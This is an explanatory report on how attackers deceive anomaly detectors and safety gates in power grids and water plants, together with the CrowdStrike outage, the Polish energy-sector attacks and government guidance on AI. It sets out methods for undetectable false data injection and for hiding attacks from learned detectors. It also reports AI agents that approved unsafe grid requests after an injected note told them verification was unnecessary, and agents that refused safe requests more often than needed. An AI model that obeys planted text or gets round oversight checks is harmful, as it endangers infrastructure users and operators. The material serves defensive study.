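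In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) distinguish two main kinds of consistency that a detector can check. Spatial consistency means that different sensors agree at the same moment, as when the flow from a pump matches the rise in a tank. Temporal consistency means that each sensor's readings change over time in a physically possible way. They compare a sensor whose old readings are being replayed to an outdoor security camera showing old footage, which looks fine by itself but may not match the current weather.

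Both checks measure only whether the readings agree with the model, so an attacker who knows or can learn the model can choose false readings that fit it perfectly. Unlike an attacker who disguises malware to get it past a file classifier, this one can leave the harmful part of the attack unchanged and falsify only the readings that would reveal it.

### A forgery that leaves the residual unchanged

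The control centre of a power grid cannot directly measure everything it needs to know, so it calculates the most likely state of the whole network from power and voltage readings. Engineers call this state estimation. Operators use the result to judge, for instance, whether the grid could withstand the loss of a generator. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can shift this estimate by any amount without setting off the usual alarm.

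They used a simplified, linear model of the grid:

z = Hx + e.

Here x is the true state, e is the meters' errors, and H is a table of numbers (a matrix) that describes how each reading depends on the state. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine H. If all the meters are equally accurate, the least-squares estimate of the state is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz.

The estimated state, x̂, is the one whose predicted readings, Hx̂, come closest to the actual readings, z. The alarm sounds if the difference between them, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is larger than a threshold, τ.

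Take a tiny grid with one unknown quantity and three meters. The first two meters measure the quantity itself and the third measures twice the quantity, so H = (1, 1, 2). If the true state is 10 and the meters are perfectly accurate, they read 10, 10 and 20. The estimate is

x̂ = (1×10 + 1×10 + 2×20) / (1² + 1² + 2²) = 60/6 = 10,

and the residual is zero.

Suppose that an attacker forges only the first meter, changing it to 15. The estimate becomes 65/6, or about 10.83, for which the meters should read 10.83, 10.83 and 21.67. The actual readings differ from these by 4.17, −0.83 and −1.67, so the size of the residual is

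√(4.17² + 0.83² + 1.67²) ≈ 4.56.

If the meters are normally accurate to within a few tenths, this will set off the alarm. The attacker has also barely moved the estimate.

Now suppose the attacker forges all three readings, to 15, 15 and 30. The estimate is 90/6 = 15, and the residual is zero again. Accurate meters would give exactly these readings if the state were 15, so no test of these three numbers against the grid's equations can detect the forgery.

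The same trick works for any linear grid. To shift the estimate by c, the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings. The least-squares formula turns Hc back into c, so the new estimate is x̂ + c and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual is unchanged by the attack and still contains the real meter errors, so the alarm behaves exactly as it would have without the attack.

### What the attacker must know and control

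The attacker needs to know H and be able to change the right readings, either at the meters or on their way to the control centre. Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge that both are difficult. Power companies usually keep their grid configurations secret, but the researchers say an attacker might learn about them from a mapping product that covered every power plant and major substation in North America, from satellite photographs, or by tricking employees.

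In the small example, the attacker has to control all three meters. Without control of the third, the attacker can't change its reading, so 2c must equal 0 and the estimate doesn't shift. In a large grid, the attacker needs a smaller share of the meters because each part of the state affects only a few nearby ones. The researchers simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and 300 buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Controlling four well-chosen meters was enough to introduce some undetectable error. For most individual state variables, controlling ten or fewer was enough to introduce an error of the attacker's choice.

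An attacker who cannot choose which meters to control needs many more of them. An attacker with a random 30% of the meters had about a 60% chance of finding an undetectable attack on the 300-bus grid and a 10% chance on a 118-bus grid. All these results come from simulations of the linear model, whereas real grids follow nonlinear equations. A false estimate does no damage until operators or software act on it, and the researchers left the effects of such actions for later work.

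This attack involves no AI, since the estimator and its alarm use classical statistics. A learned detector might do better because it can use information that the residual test ignores. For example, it could learn that a state of 15 is very unusual on a Sunday night, even though the readings are consistent with each other.

### Learned detectors in the power grid

Learned detectors catch attacks of the 2009 type. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on normal readings and on readings shifted in this way. The classifiers recognised further examples almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.96 to 1.00.

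Attackers can also use machine learning to forge readings without knowing H. The researchers tested the same classifiers on forgeries generated by neural networks that had learned from past measurements. The scores fell to between 0 and 0.69, and one classifier scored 0 on all six combinations of attack and test grid. The classifiers had not been trained on such forgeries, so adding them to the training data might solve the problem.

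In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) trained their detectors on examples of the attack. They simulated a 300-bus grid using a year of real hourly demand from PJM, an American grid operator, and placed sensors at 87 buses. The attacker has past readings from the sensors they control, but no map of the grid or information about the detectors. A neural network learns from those readings how power and voltage vary together, then generates changes to the readings that fit the pattern.

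The researchers set ten learned detectors to allow false alarms in 5% of normal hours. On average, the detectors missed the forged readings 84% of the time, and the attack got past the classical residual test about as often. The detectors' miss rate was 82% when the attacker controlled a tenth of the sensors and 78% when the attacker controlled all of them. The attack made the control centre misjudge local demand, with errors that added up to 22% of total demand on average.

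Some of the detectors also received measurements of how far the readings departed from the grid's physical equations. This helped a great deal against simpler attacks. One ordinary neural network missed 90% of readings that an attacker had changed at random, while its physics-informed version missed 5%. The best physics-informed detector missed 11% on average across all eight attacks in the study, but 74% when facing the new attack.

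The 84% miss rate applies to a single hour. During a long attack, a detector would raise an alarm in about 16% of hours, or nearly four times a day, compared with about once a day in normal operation. An operator who counted alarms over a week could notice the difference. An attack that needs only an hour or two would probably go unnoticed. Detections may also cluster in certain hours, which would make the count less reliable.

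### Readings that are too clean

Liu, Wu and Liu found that AI-generated forgeries can fit the grid's equations too well. Their attackers' neural networks learned to minimise squared error, which favours an average of the plausible readings, and random meter errors largely cancel out in an average. On the 118-bus grid, the usual measure of squared residuals had a median of 355 for real readings and 8 to 16 for forged ones.

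The standard alarm sounds only when the residual is large, so it caught at most 5% of the forgeries, which is about the same as its false alarm rate. The researchers added a lower threshold so that the alarm also sounds when the residual is suspiciously small. This version caught 89% to 99% of the forgeries, with false alarms on about 4% of normal readings. It needs no examples of attacks or new equipment, and adds less than a millionth of a second to each calculation.

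Operators could adopt this inexpensive improvement now, but it covers a narrow class of attacks. Detection fell to 70% in a test where the errors of different meters were correlated. The researchers also excluded attackers who adapt to the lower threshold, most obviously by adding random noise to the forged readings. The 2009 attack also passes the new test because it leaves the residual unchanged. Islam and colleagues' attack adds its changes to real readings, so it may keep much of their noise, although neither team tested this.

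### Hiding attacks on water systems

Water plants offer a clearer test of detectors that learn everything from data. Erba and colleagues attacked a detector built around an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. Because this one was trained on normal readings, it reproduces normal combinations of readings accurately and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the average squared error in the reproduction is too large.

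The researchers used two datasets. BATADAL, from a competition held in 2016 and 2017, simulates a town's water network with 43 sensors. WADI comes from a physical testbed at a university in Singapore, and they used data from 82 of its sensors. They measured recall, the share of time steps during an attack that the detector flags. Without concealment, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

The researchers assumed that the attacker could intercept readings on their way from the plant's local controllers to the central monitoring system. They compared three methods of concealment:

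- A replay attacker sends old readings from the same time of day.
- An attacker who has a copy of the detector keeps adjusting whichever reading fits worst until the error is small enough.
- An attacker who knows only that the detector uses deep learning records normal readings and trains a separate network to make abnormal readings look normal.

The table shows the detector's recall when each attacker could forge readings from every sensor, and when they could forge readings only from the sensors connected to one controller.

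| Concealment | BATADAL, all sensors | BATADAL, one controller | WADI, all sensors | WADI, one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Copy of the detector | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Separate network | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Replaying old readings is simple and hides an attack almost perfectly if the attacker controls every sensor, but it is unreliable otherwise. In another BATADAL test, in which the attacker could choose the sensors, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 made detection more likely than no concealment, because the old readings contradicted the live ones. The other two methods avoid most of these contradictions. On WADI, an attacker with a copy of the detector reduced recall to 0.12 by forging the readings of only four of the 82 sensors.

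Attackers also needed little knowledge of the detector. On WADI, 16 hours of normal readings were enough to train a concealment network that reduced the detector's recall to 0.24. Forged readings from the BATADAL version also worked, unchanged, against two other types of neural network. This is possible because all these detectors learn the plant's normal behaviour, which an attacker can learn too.

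A detector with low recall can still catch a long attack. This version of BATADAL has a reading every 15 minutes, so a day-long attack covers 96 time steps. A recall of 0.14 would still produce about 13 alarms, and one might be enough to make an operator investigate. Short attacks are more dangerous because they cover fewer readings. The researchers installed the detector at the WADI testbed and carried out five manipulations lasting between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four without concealment and none with either learned or detector-guided concealment. In this test, the attacker controlled all the sensors, and the researchers simulated the interception of the readings.

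Adversarial training, a common defence for file classifiers, was not available here because it requires examples labelled as attacks. These detectors learn only from normal operation, since few plants have records of real attacks.

Erba and Tippenhauer then tested four detectors that use other methods and found three of them vulnerable to even simpler forgeries. In some cases, an attacker reduced recall to zero by reporting a constant value. A person looking at the screen would probably have noticed a flat line where the reading normally moves. Some published detectors examine each sensor separately, so they can't detect when one reading contradicts the others.

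### Physical checks written by a language model

Engineers can write checks that test relationships an attacker would struggle to fake. A pump that is switched off should have no flow, and the change in a tank's level should match the flow in and out. Writing these checks takes expert work at every plant. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, gave this work to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. In a little over three minutes, the model read a description of the BATADAL network, proposed checks and tested each against normal data. The result was a fixed program of about 20 formulas that runs without the model, so an attacker cannot mislead it by planting text.

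On BATADAL's test attacks, the new checks averaged an F1 score of 0.878, compared with 0.504 for the best of six other detectors. They flagged 87% of the attacked hours, while that detector flagged 35%. The difference was largest for four attacks whose effects the attacker had hidden by replaying or shifting readings. The new checks flagged 82% to 99% of each of these attacks, and none of the other detectors flagged more than 36%.

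A tank's level varies a lot over a normal day, so a detector based on overall variation treats a replayed level as normal. But the pressures at two stations on the same pipe always stay close together, so a forgery that is tiny compared with the daily variation can be very large compared with the normal gap between those pressures. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to forge all the readings in every check that the attack disturbs, including many from sensors far from the damaged equipment.

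The checks flagged only 19% of one attack. The attacker changed the reading of a tank's level on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the monitoring system stayed within its normal range.

The results are encouraging, but BATADAL's attackers designed their forgeries years before these checks existed, and nobody in this study tried to adapt the attacks to the checks. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) also notes that BATADAL is entirely simulated. The language model might have seen this well-known dataset during training, but the researchers repeated the test with anonymous signal names and only a one-sentence description of the plant and still got a score of 0.858, so memory is unlikely to explain much of the result.

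Checks also have to suit the plant. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) reports that a detector designed for another industrial dataset produced a larger share of false alarms when its developers applied it to BATADAL without changes. That system also uses a language model, but only to explain alarms the detector has raised. This saves computation, but the model cannot help with forged readings that raise no alarm.

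In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), an off-the-shelf language model classified messages between industrial devices about as well as detectors trained for the task. The researchers support using it for triage under human review. The result shows only that the model can recognise the attacks in two public datasets, which is much easier than recognising readings forged to look normal.

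### Protecting the meters

The attack a = Hc no longer works if the meters the attacker cannot forge are enough to determine the whole state, because faking any shift in the state would require changing at least one protected reading. In the three-meter example, protecting one meter is enough.

A real grid needs at least as many protected meters as it has state variables. The 300-bus grid has 299 state variables in the linear model, so the operator would have to protect a well-chosen set of at least 299 of its 1,122 meters. With fewer, an attacker who controlled all the other meters could always find an undetectable attack.

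Meters are usually protected by having them sign their readings cryptographically, so that the control centre can recognise a forgery. Erba and colleagues point out that many industrial devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption, and that adding either one burdens normal operation. Signatures also protect the readings only until the control centre has verified them, so an intruder on the computer that runs the detector could still forge them after that.

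### Using independent readings to check a decision

A cheaper option is to protect or consult a few meters only when a decision depends on them. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested this on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. The installations' owners ask to send more power into the grid, and the operator should refuse any request that would raise the voltage above a safe limit. An AI agent may recommend whether to approve a request, but a separate program, the safety gate, runs the request through a model of the grid before anyone carries it out.

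The agent and the gate rely on the same readings, so an attacker who forges the solar data can lead both to the same wrong conclusion. Much of the data they rely on passes through the cloud services of the companies that make the solar equipment, and Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the products and cloud platforms of three major manufacturers.

Xia's alternative gate reads up to four household smart meters near where the voltage would rise most. Their data travels by a separate route that the attacker does not control. The gate can also carry out part of the request as a test and check that the voltage responds as predicted. The table shows how often each gate approved unsafe requests when the solar data was forged, and how often it rejected safe ones when the data was genuine.

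| Safety gate | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model and residual test | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Independent meters | 3% | 21% |
| Test step | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters and test step | 3% | 22% |

Without forged data, the first gate would have stopped 99% of the same unsafe requests. Making it stricter is a poor remedy, since an attacker who knows the margin can forge slightly lower voltages. The independent meters work much better, but ordinary meter errors cause the gate to refuse some safe requests. It should refuse a smaller share of them in everyday use, because all the safe requests in the test would have brought the voltage to within 1% of the limit.

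Xia also tested a gate that added the four meters to the state estimate instead of checking them directly. With both gates set to reject about the same share of safe requests, this one approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check. The genuine readings are outnumbered by forged ones in the estimate, so they move the result only about a sixth of the way back towards the truth.

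Xia then designed attacks against each gate. The first version of the independent gate approved 87% of unsafe requests under such an attack, because it still used the solar owners' reports of their current output to predict the voltage rise. Forging those reports undid most of the benefit of four meters that had not been tampered with. After Xia replaced the reports with limits the operator had set, the gate approved 20%. The gate that added the meters to its estimate approved 78%.

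### Deliberate test signals

Operators can also test readings by physical watermarking, which means making small random changes to commands, such as a pump's speed setting, and checking whether the readings respond. If an attacker replays old readings, they will not show the effects of these changes. This would be a natural defence against a recording like the one Stuxnet played, provided that the attacker cannot see the changes and calculate how the readings should respond.

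A moving-target defence changes the grid itself, so the attacker's knowledge of H becomes outdated. Suppose the operator adjusts a line in the small example so that the third meter now measures 2.2 times the state. Honest meters would read 10, 10 and 22. An attacker who still relies on the old H adds 5, 5 and 10, which gives 15, 15 and 32. The estimate is then about 14.68 and the residual is 0.54. Before the change, the same attack would have left a residual of zero.

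Whether 0.54 sets off an alarm depends on the meters' normal errors. A larger adjustment would make the forgery easier to detect but would disturb the grid more. The operator also needs equipment that can change a line's properties. The changes have to be repeated, because an attacker who keeps watching the readings can learn the new H.

A test signal has to suit the kind of deception. Xia's test step did almost nothing against forged solar data, as the table shows, because the forgery changed the apparent voltage but not the predicted rise. The step helped more when the operator's records were wrong. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Adding the test step reduced this to 21%, and adding the independent meters as well reduced it to 12%. In 0.1% of the cases with wrong phase records, the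 test itself pushed the voltage over the limit.

### Agents that asked for a second reading

Xia also tested whether AI agents would fall for the forged data if no gate protected the grid. The agents, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, could run the grid model, read smart meters and approve or refuse requests. A simple program that trusted the grid model carried out every unsafe request. The agents faced 174 unsafe requests with forged data and caused no violations. Without being told to, they checked the smart meters in at least 89% of cases and noticed that the voltages were higher than the estimate.

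The agents behaved better than most of the earlier experiments would suggest, but this depended on their own choices. When Xia added a note that seemed to come from the solar companies' representative and said no verification was necessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests, Sonnet approved one, and Opus approved none. Haiku had read no meters in its two cases. Sonnet had read twelve, but not where the voltage was due to rise most. The independent gate, which does not read notes, blocked all three approvals.

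The agents were also more cautious than the gate. They allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra solar power that the grid could safely have taken, while the gate allowed 96% when the simple program made the requests. A grid operator who expected no attacks might therefore still prefer the gate.

### Use in working plants

There seem to be no public figures on how many power grids and water plants use learned detectors. Islam and colleagues say these detectors are becoming more common, but Liu, Wu and Liu still describe the residual test as the standard defence in state estimation. Nearly all the experiments in this section used simulations, and the main exception used a testbed built for research.

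The detection rates may therefore be poor predictors of how well a detector would work at any particular plant. A real control room has operators who know the equipment, telephone calls from field staff and customers who complain when the water stops. It also has broken sensors and outdated records, which cause false alarms and make forged readings harder to spot. A plant without a learned detector has no neural network to fool, but if it relies on the residual test, it is still vulnerable to the method from 2009.

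## How one failure spreads across infrastructure: the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

An attacker who forges the readings at one water plant can harm the people it serves. If hundreds of plants rely on the same detector, a trick that works at one may work at all. There seems to be no public record of such an attack on an AI defender, but an accident in July 2024 gives some idea of the possible scale. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services.

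The CrowdStrike outage shows what happens when one security tool with deep access to its customers' computers fails across many organizations at once. It did not involve an attack on CrowdStrike or a deceived AI system.

### The faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. It contains AI models, but the company also sends it frequent small updates that describe suspicious behaviour to look for. The faulty update was one of these, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that such updates are separate from the AI models.

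The update required the sensor to check 21 values, but the sensor's own code supplied only 20. When the sensor looked for the missing value, it read memory it should not have read and crashed. This took down the whole computer because the Falcon sensor works partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor and block almost anything. Most programs can crash without stopping the rest of the computer. The sensor also starts early, to catch malware that launches before other programs, so restarting an affected computer often led to another crash.

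Four earlier updates of the same type had worked because none of them used the 21st value, so the fault lay dormant, like a backdoor, until an update happened to trigger it. The program that checks updates before release also missed the error, because it was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike says it released the update because of earlier testing, trust in the checking program and the success of the previous four updates. Taddeo and colleagues had warned against relying on this sort of track record.

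CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, beginning with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent the small updates to everyone at once. It released the faulty one at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

### Damage and recovery

The outage affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of them ran critical services. Several American airlines grounded flights. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) reports that Delta had the most trouble, with more than 5,500 cancellations by the following Monday. Banks struggled to process transactions, hospitals cancelled surgeries, and the outage disrupted some emergency 911 systems.

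The best measurements come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used scans of American hospitals' internet services that were already running to detect ransomware attacks. On 19 July, the researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. They identified 239 disrupted services that patients or the staff treating them used directly, such as systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. About 58% of all disrupted hospital services recovered within six hours, but 7.8% were down for more than 48. The data did not show what happened inside the hospitals, so the researchers do not know how often staff worked around the problem or whether any patient was harmed.

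Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed. Someone usually had to go to each machine and fix it by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and published its estimate after only five days, so the total is rough. Its comparison of industries is more informative, with six airlines losing about $860 million between them and 130 manufacturers losing $36 million. *CrowdStrike outage*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, found minimal harm to consumers.

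### What carries over to a deceived AI

An AI defender can have as many customers as the Falcon sensor and as much power over their systems. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can isolate computers and disable accounts. If an attacker found false evidence that made such a tool isolate healthy machines, and planted it in many customers' logs, the result could be much like the outage of July 2024, because an airline can't check in passengers on an isolated computer any more than on a crashed one. Recovery should be faster, though, if staff can reverse the isolation remotely.

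The comparison works less well for missed attacks. The outage was obvious within minutes, but a detector that misclassifies an intruder as an employee keeps running normally, perhaps for months. Unlike the faulty update, a miss also does no damage by itself. The attacker still has to break into each utility and do something harmful there, which takes a lot of work.

CrowdStrike's main remedy is also better suited to catching crashes than deception. The company now sends each update to a small group of computers first and checks for crashes, a jump in false alarms or poor performance before releasing it more widely. An update that made a detector easier to deceive would pass this test, because a missed attack causes none of these problems. CrowdStrike also lets customers decide when to receive the small updates. A customer who waits a week is safer from a faulty update, but spends that week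 exposed to any new kind of attack the update was meant to stop.

### Two hundred utilities and one trick

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many systems fail together because they share the same part. Suppose 200 utilities use AI detectors and a given trick has a 1% chance of fooling each one. On average, the trick will work at two utilities, whether or not the detectors share parts. But if they share the part it exploits, the trick is much more likely to work at many utilities at once.

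If the detectors fail independently, the chance that exactly k of them are fooled is

P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200−k),

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k utilities out of 200. Adding up the results for k = 10 and above gives about 0.004%. If all the utilities use the same model and it always fails at every site together, the chance that ten or more are fooled is 1%, or about 250 times as high, and then all 200 are fooled.

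The table adds a case in which four suppliers each serve 50 utilities and their models fail independently of one another.

| Arrangement | At least one utility fooled | Ten or more fooled | All 200 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent detectors | 87% | 0.004% | practically never |
| Four suppliers, 50 utilities each | 3.9% | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared model | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If 200 utilities share a model that misses 1% of tricks, the advantage is that the other 99% fail everywhere. If each utility has an independent detector with the same miss rate, most tricks work somewhere, but they deceive only two utilities on average. A country that could easily cope with two deceived utilities but not with 200 should prefer the independent detectors. Dividing the utilities equally among four suppliers makes a failure at ten or more utilities more likely than using one supplier,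 but usually limits the failure to 50 utilities.

These figures are for a trick chosen at random, but an attacker with a private copy of the shared model can keep testing tricks until one works, and that trick would then work at every utility. Independent detectors would not stop this attacker, but the attacker would have to obtain 200 different detectors and search for a trick that works against each one. That extra work is a good reason to value variety even if every detector has the same error rate.

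### How much real systems share

Real utilities fall somewhere between these extremes. Two that use the same model may still get different results, because they keep different logs and give the model different instructions. Nakajima found that the wording of an analyst's request can decide whether planted text works. But using different suppliers does not guarantee that their models will fail independently, since Friendly Fire worked on models from two companies. If one in ten of the tricks that fool one supplier's model also fooled the other three, the chance that all 200 utilities are fooled would be about one in 1,000 instead of one in 100 million.

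The 2024 outage roughly shows how far customers of one supplier fail together. Cho and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's claim that 298 of the 500 largest American companies used its software, and Parametrix found that the outage affected 125 of the 500. Even if all 125 were customers, more than half of CrowdStrike's customers in this group escaped measurable loss. The update crashed only Windows computers that were online during a 78-minute period starting just after midnight in New York. Differences in operating systems and in when computers were online therefore limited the damage, though nobody had planned them as a defence. The FCA reports that some financial firms have since considered buying devices with different operating systems for this reason.

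The market for endpoint security, software that protects individual computers, is concentrated but far from a monopoly. CrowdStrike was the largest supplier in 2023, with 17.7% of the market, according to *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing. If 200 utilities bought their software in the same proportions, about 35 would use CrowdStrike. But a supplier's share can be higher in a particular sector than in the whole market. The outage affected less than 1% of Windows machines, yet it coincided with disruptions at a third of the hospitals in the study.

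There seem to be no public figures on how many utilities use AI defenders that depend on the same model. Most of the language models in the experiments described so far come from a few developers, especially Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This reflects the researchers' choices, not market share, but it suggests that products sold under different names could easily share a model. A utility that buys a second detector as an independent check should therefore ask which model it runs on.

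### Sabotage at Polish energy plants

Attackers already try to damage many energy sites at once. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, they struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. The attackers relied largely on stolen or default passwords, and there is no sign that anyone deceived an AI defender.

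The farms all used the same brand of firewall, which accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication, and the same make of communications device, which still had its default password. CERT Polska adds that energy companies often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many farms. The attackers appear to have automated some of the damage. Where operators had changed the password on a control-room computer, the attackers tried to guess it, failed and left that computer undamaged.

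At the large heat plant, intruders had been active on and off since March. Endpoint security software raised an alert about an apparent attempt to steal passwords, but intruders later copied the plant's entire database of user accounts. In December, the same software, which is the kind of tool that caused the 2024 outage, prevented serious damage by blocking an attempt to erase data across the network. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible for both the earlier activity and the December attempt.

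The attackers also hit a smaller heat plant that serves about 50,000 people, stopping a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed they had caused the failure by mistake and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. Its inquiry took more than three months, and its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) concludes that the attackers got in through a wind farm. Both sites were connected to a grid operator's private mobile network, which allowed any device on it to contact any other. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that the sites had no other direct relationship.

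The failure at the smaller plant was obvious, but the staff misunderstood its cause even though no one had fed them false readings. If an attacker had also deceived the plant's detector, the innocent explanation would have been even more convincing.

Accounts differ on how close Poland came to a disaster. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* states that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska describes the large plant as a supplier of heat, and cites analyses showing that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. Britain, EU states and CERT Polska blame Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two security firms had earlier named a different group.

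### What raises the stakes in infrastructure

A company that loses a database can often restore a copy, but no backup can undo the harm a town may suffer without heating in a snowstorm. Defenders of infrastructure also have less room for error because its equipment is often old or hard to update. Some of the Polish controllers could check whether new internal software was genuine, but the feature was off by default and nobody had switched it on. The attackers disabled controllers at most of the farms by installing corrupted software.

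Recovery tends to be slow because staff have to visit the failed equipment, as they had to visit each crashed computer in 2024. Substations at wind farms normally have no staff on site. The attackers in the Polish case also gave devices new passwords and unreachable addresses, apparently to delay repairs. The smaller heat plant recovered quickly because its operators were present and had backups of the control programs. They began restoring the controllers about half an hour after the shutdown, while the attackers were still in the network. Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased their logs, which made the investigation harder.

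One operator's failure can harm others. The FCA found that some of the financial firms affected in 2024 provided services to other firms, which spread the disruption. Electricity failures can spread much further, since water pumps, hospitals and mobile networks all need power. If the same trick worked on many utilities at once, there would be fewer unaffected neighbours to send engineers and spare parts.

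Finally, containment can itself stop a service, depending on the equipment. In the Polish attacks, the wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, so cutting such a farm off from the network may be a reasonable response to an intruder. At the smaller heat plant, however, the turbine stopped when the attackers stopped its controllers. An AI agent that shut those controllers down to protect them would have caused the same outage. Operators need to work out in advance which machines can keep running when isolated, because an agent cannot safely find this out during an attack.

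### Why small utilities might still share a tool

Many utilities cannot afford independent detectors. A small water company with no security staff cannot realistically run its own security operations center, so without a shared AI tool it may have nobody reading its alerts.

Suppose that each of 200 small utilities has a 20% chance of a damaging break-in each year without the tool and a 5% chance with it. The tool cuts the expected number of break-ins from 40 to 10. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that attackers find one trick that lets them damage all 200. This adds an average of two break-ins a year, for a total of 12. These numbers are invented, but they show how large the benefit could be even with a serious risk that every utility's defenses fail in the same way.

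The average does not include the extra harm when all 200 utilities fail together. The tool prevents 30 separate break-ins a year, so a joint failure with a 1% chance each year would have to be as bad as 3,000 separate break-ins to cancel the benefit, or 15 times the usual damage at each utility. That is hard to imagine for small water companies that are far apart. It is easier to imagine for connected power companies that rely on one another to restore supply, so the argument for sharing is weaker for them.

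Another advantage of a shared tool is that when one customer discovers a trick that deceives it, the supplier can correct it for everyone, just as CrowdStrike withdrew its update worldwide in 78 minutes. With 200 different detectors, someone would have to check and repair each one. Small utilities should still begin with cheaper measures that need no AI, such as changing default passwords, which would have blocked much of the damage at the Polish farms.

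The benefit of a quick repair depends on somebody noticing the deception. The decoy accounts and servers that SANS recommends could help. Suppose that an intruder has a 10% chance of touching one at each utility. An attack on 20 utilities would then set off at least one alarm with a probability of

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%,

if the utilities place their decoys independently. An attack on a single utility would have a 90% chance of escaping notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to use a widely effective trick at only a few sites.

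## Government rules for critical infrastructure and the value of human approval

A small water company cannot hire a team to attack its own AI detector, so it has to rely on others to judge how far to trust it. Governments published several documents on the subject between December 2025 and July 2026. Most are voluntary for infrastructure operators, and the most detailed ones all rely heavily on a person to approve the AI's important actions.

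### Advice on AI in industrial plants

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It covers all uses of AI in operational technology, from predicting generator failures to detecting attacks. Under its disclaimer, every action in it is voluntary.

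The agencies warn that attackers can manipulate an AI's data, its model or the software around it to cause wrong results or get past safety measures. They mention prompt injection and data poisoning, but much of the document concerns ordinary failures, such as a model that becomes less accurate as the plant changes. Their most useful advice against deception is to train staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For example, an operator can walk to a tank and look at the water level, which provides evidence that an intruder on the network cannot forge.

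The agencies write that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. They advise operators to limit any AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They also say the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

They prefer designs in which the plant sends its data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back into the OT network. A deceived AI then couldn't affect the equipment directly, but it could still report that all was well.

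The agencies also suggest contract terms that would require a supplier to tell its customers if it discovers signs that its AI can give improper advice, and would let customers switch AI features off. A large power company can probably insist on such terms, but a small utility may have to accept whatever contract the supplier offers.

### Advice on agents

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). This guidance is also not binding, but it covers deception in much more detail. It describes prompt injection, poisoned training data and altered inputs that make a security system misclassify an attack. It also warns that an attacker could use a compromised agent like a corrupt employee, to steal data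 or disable defences while the agent seems to work normally.

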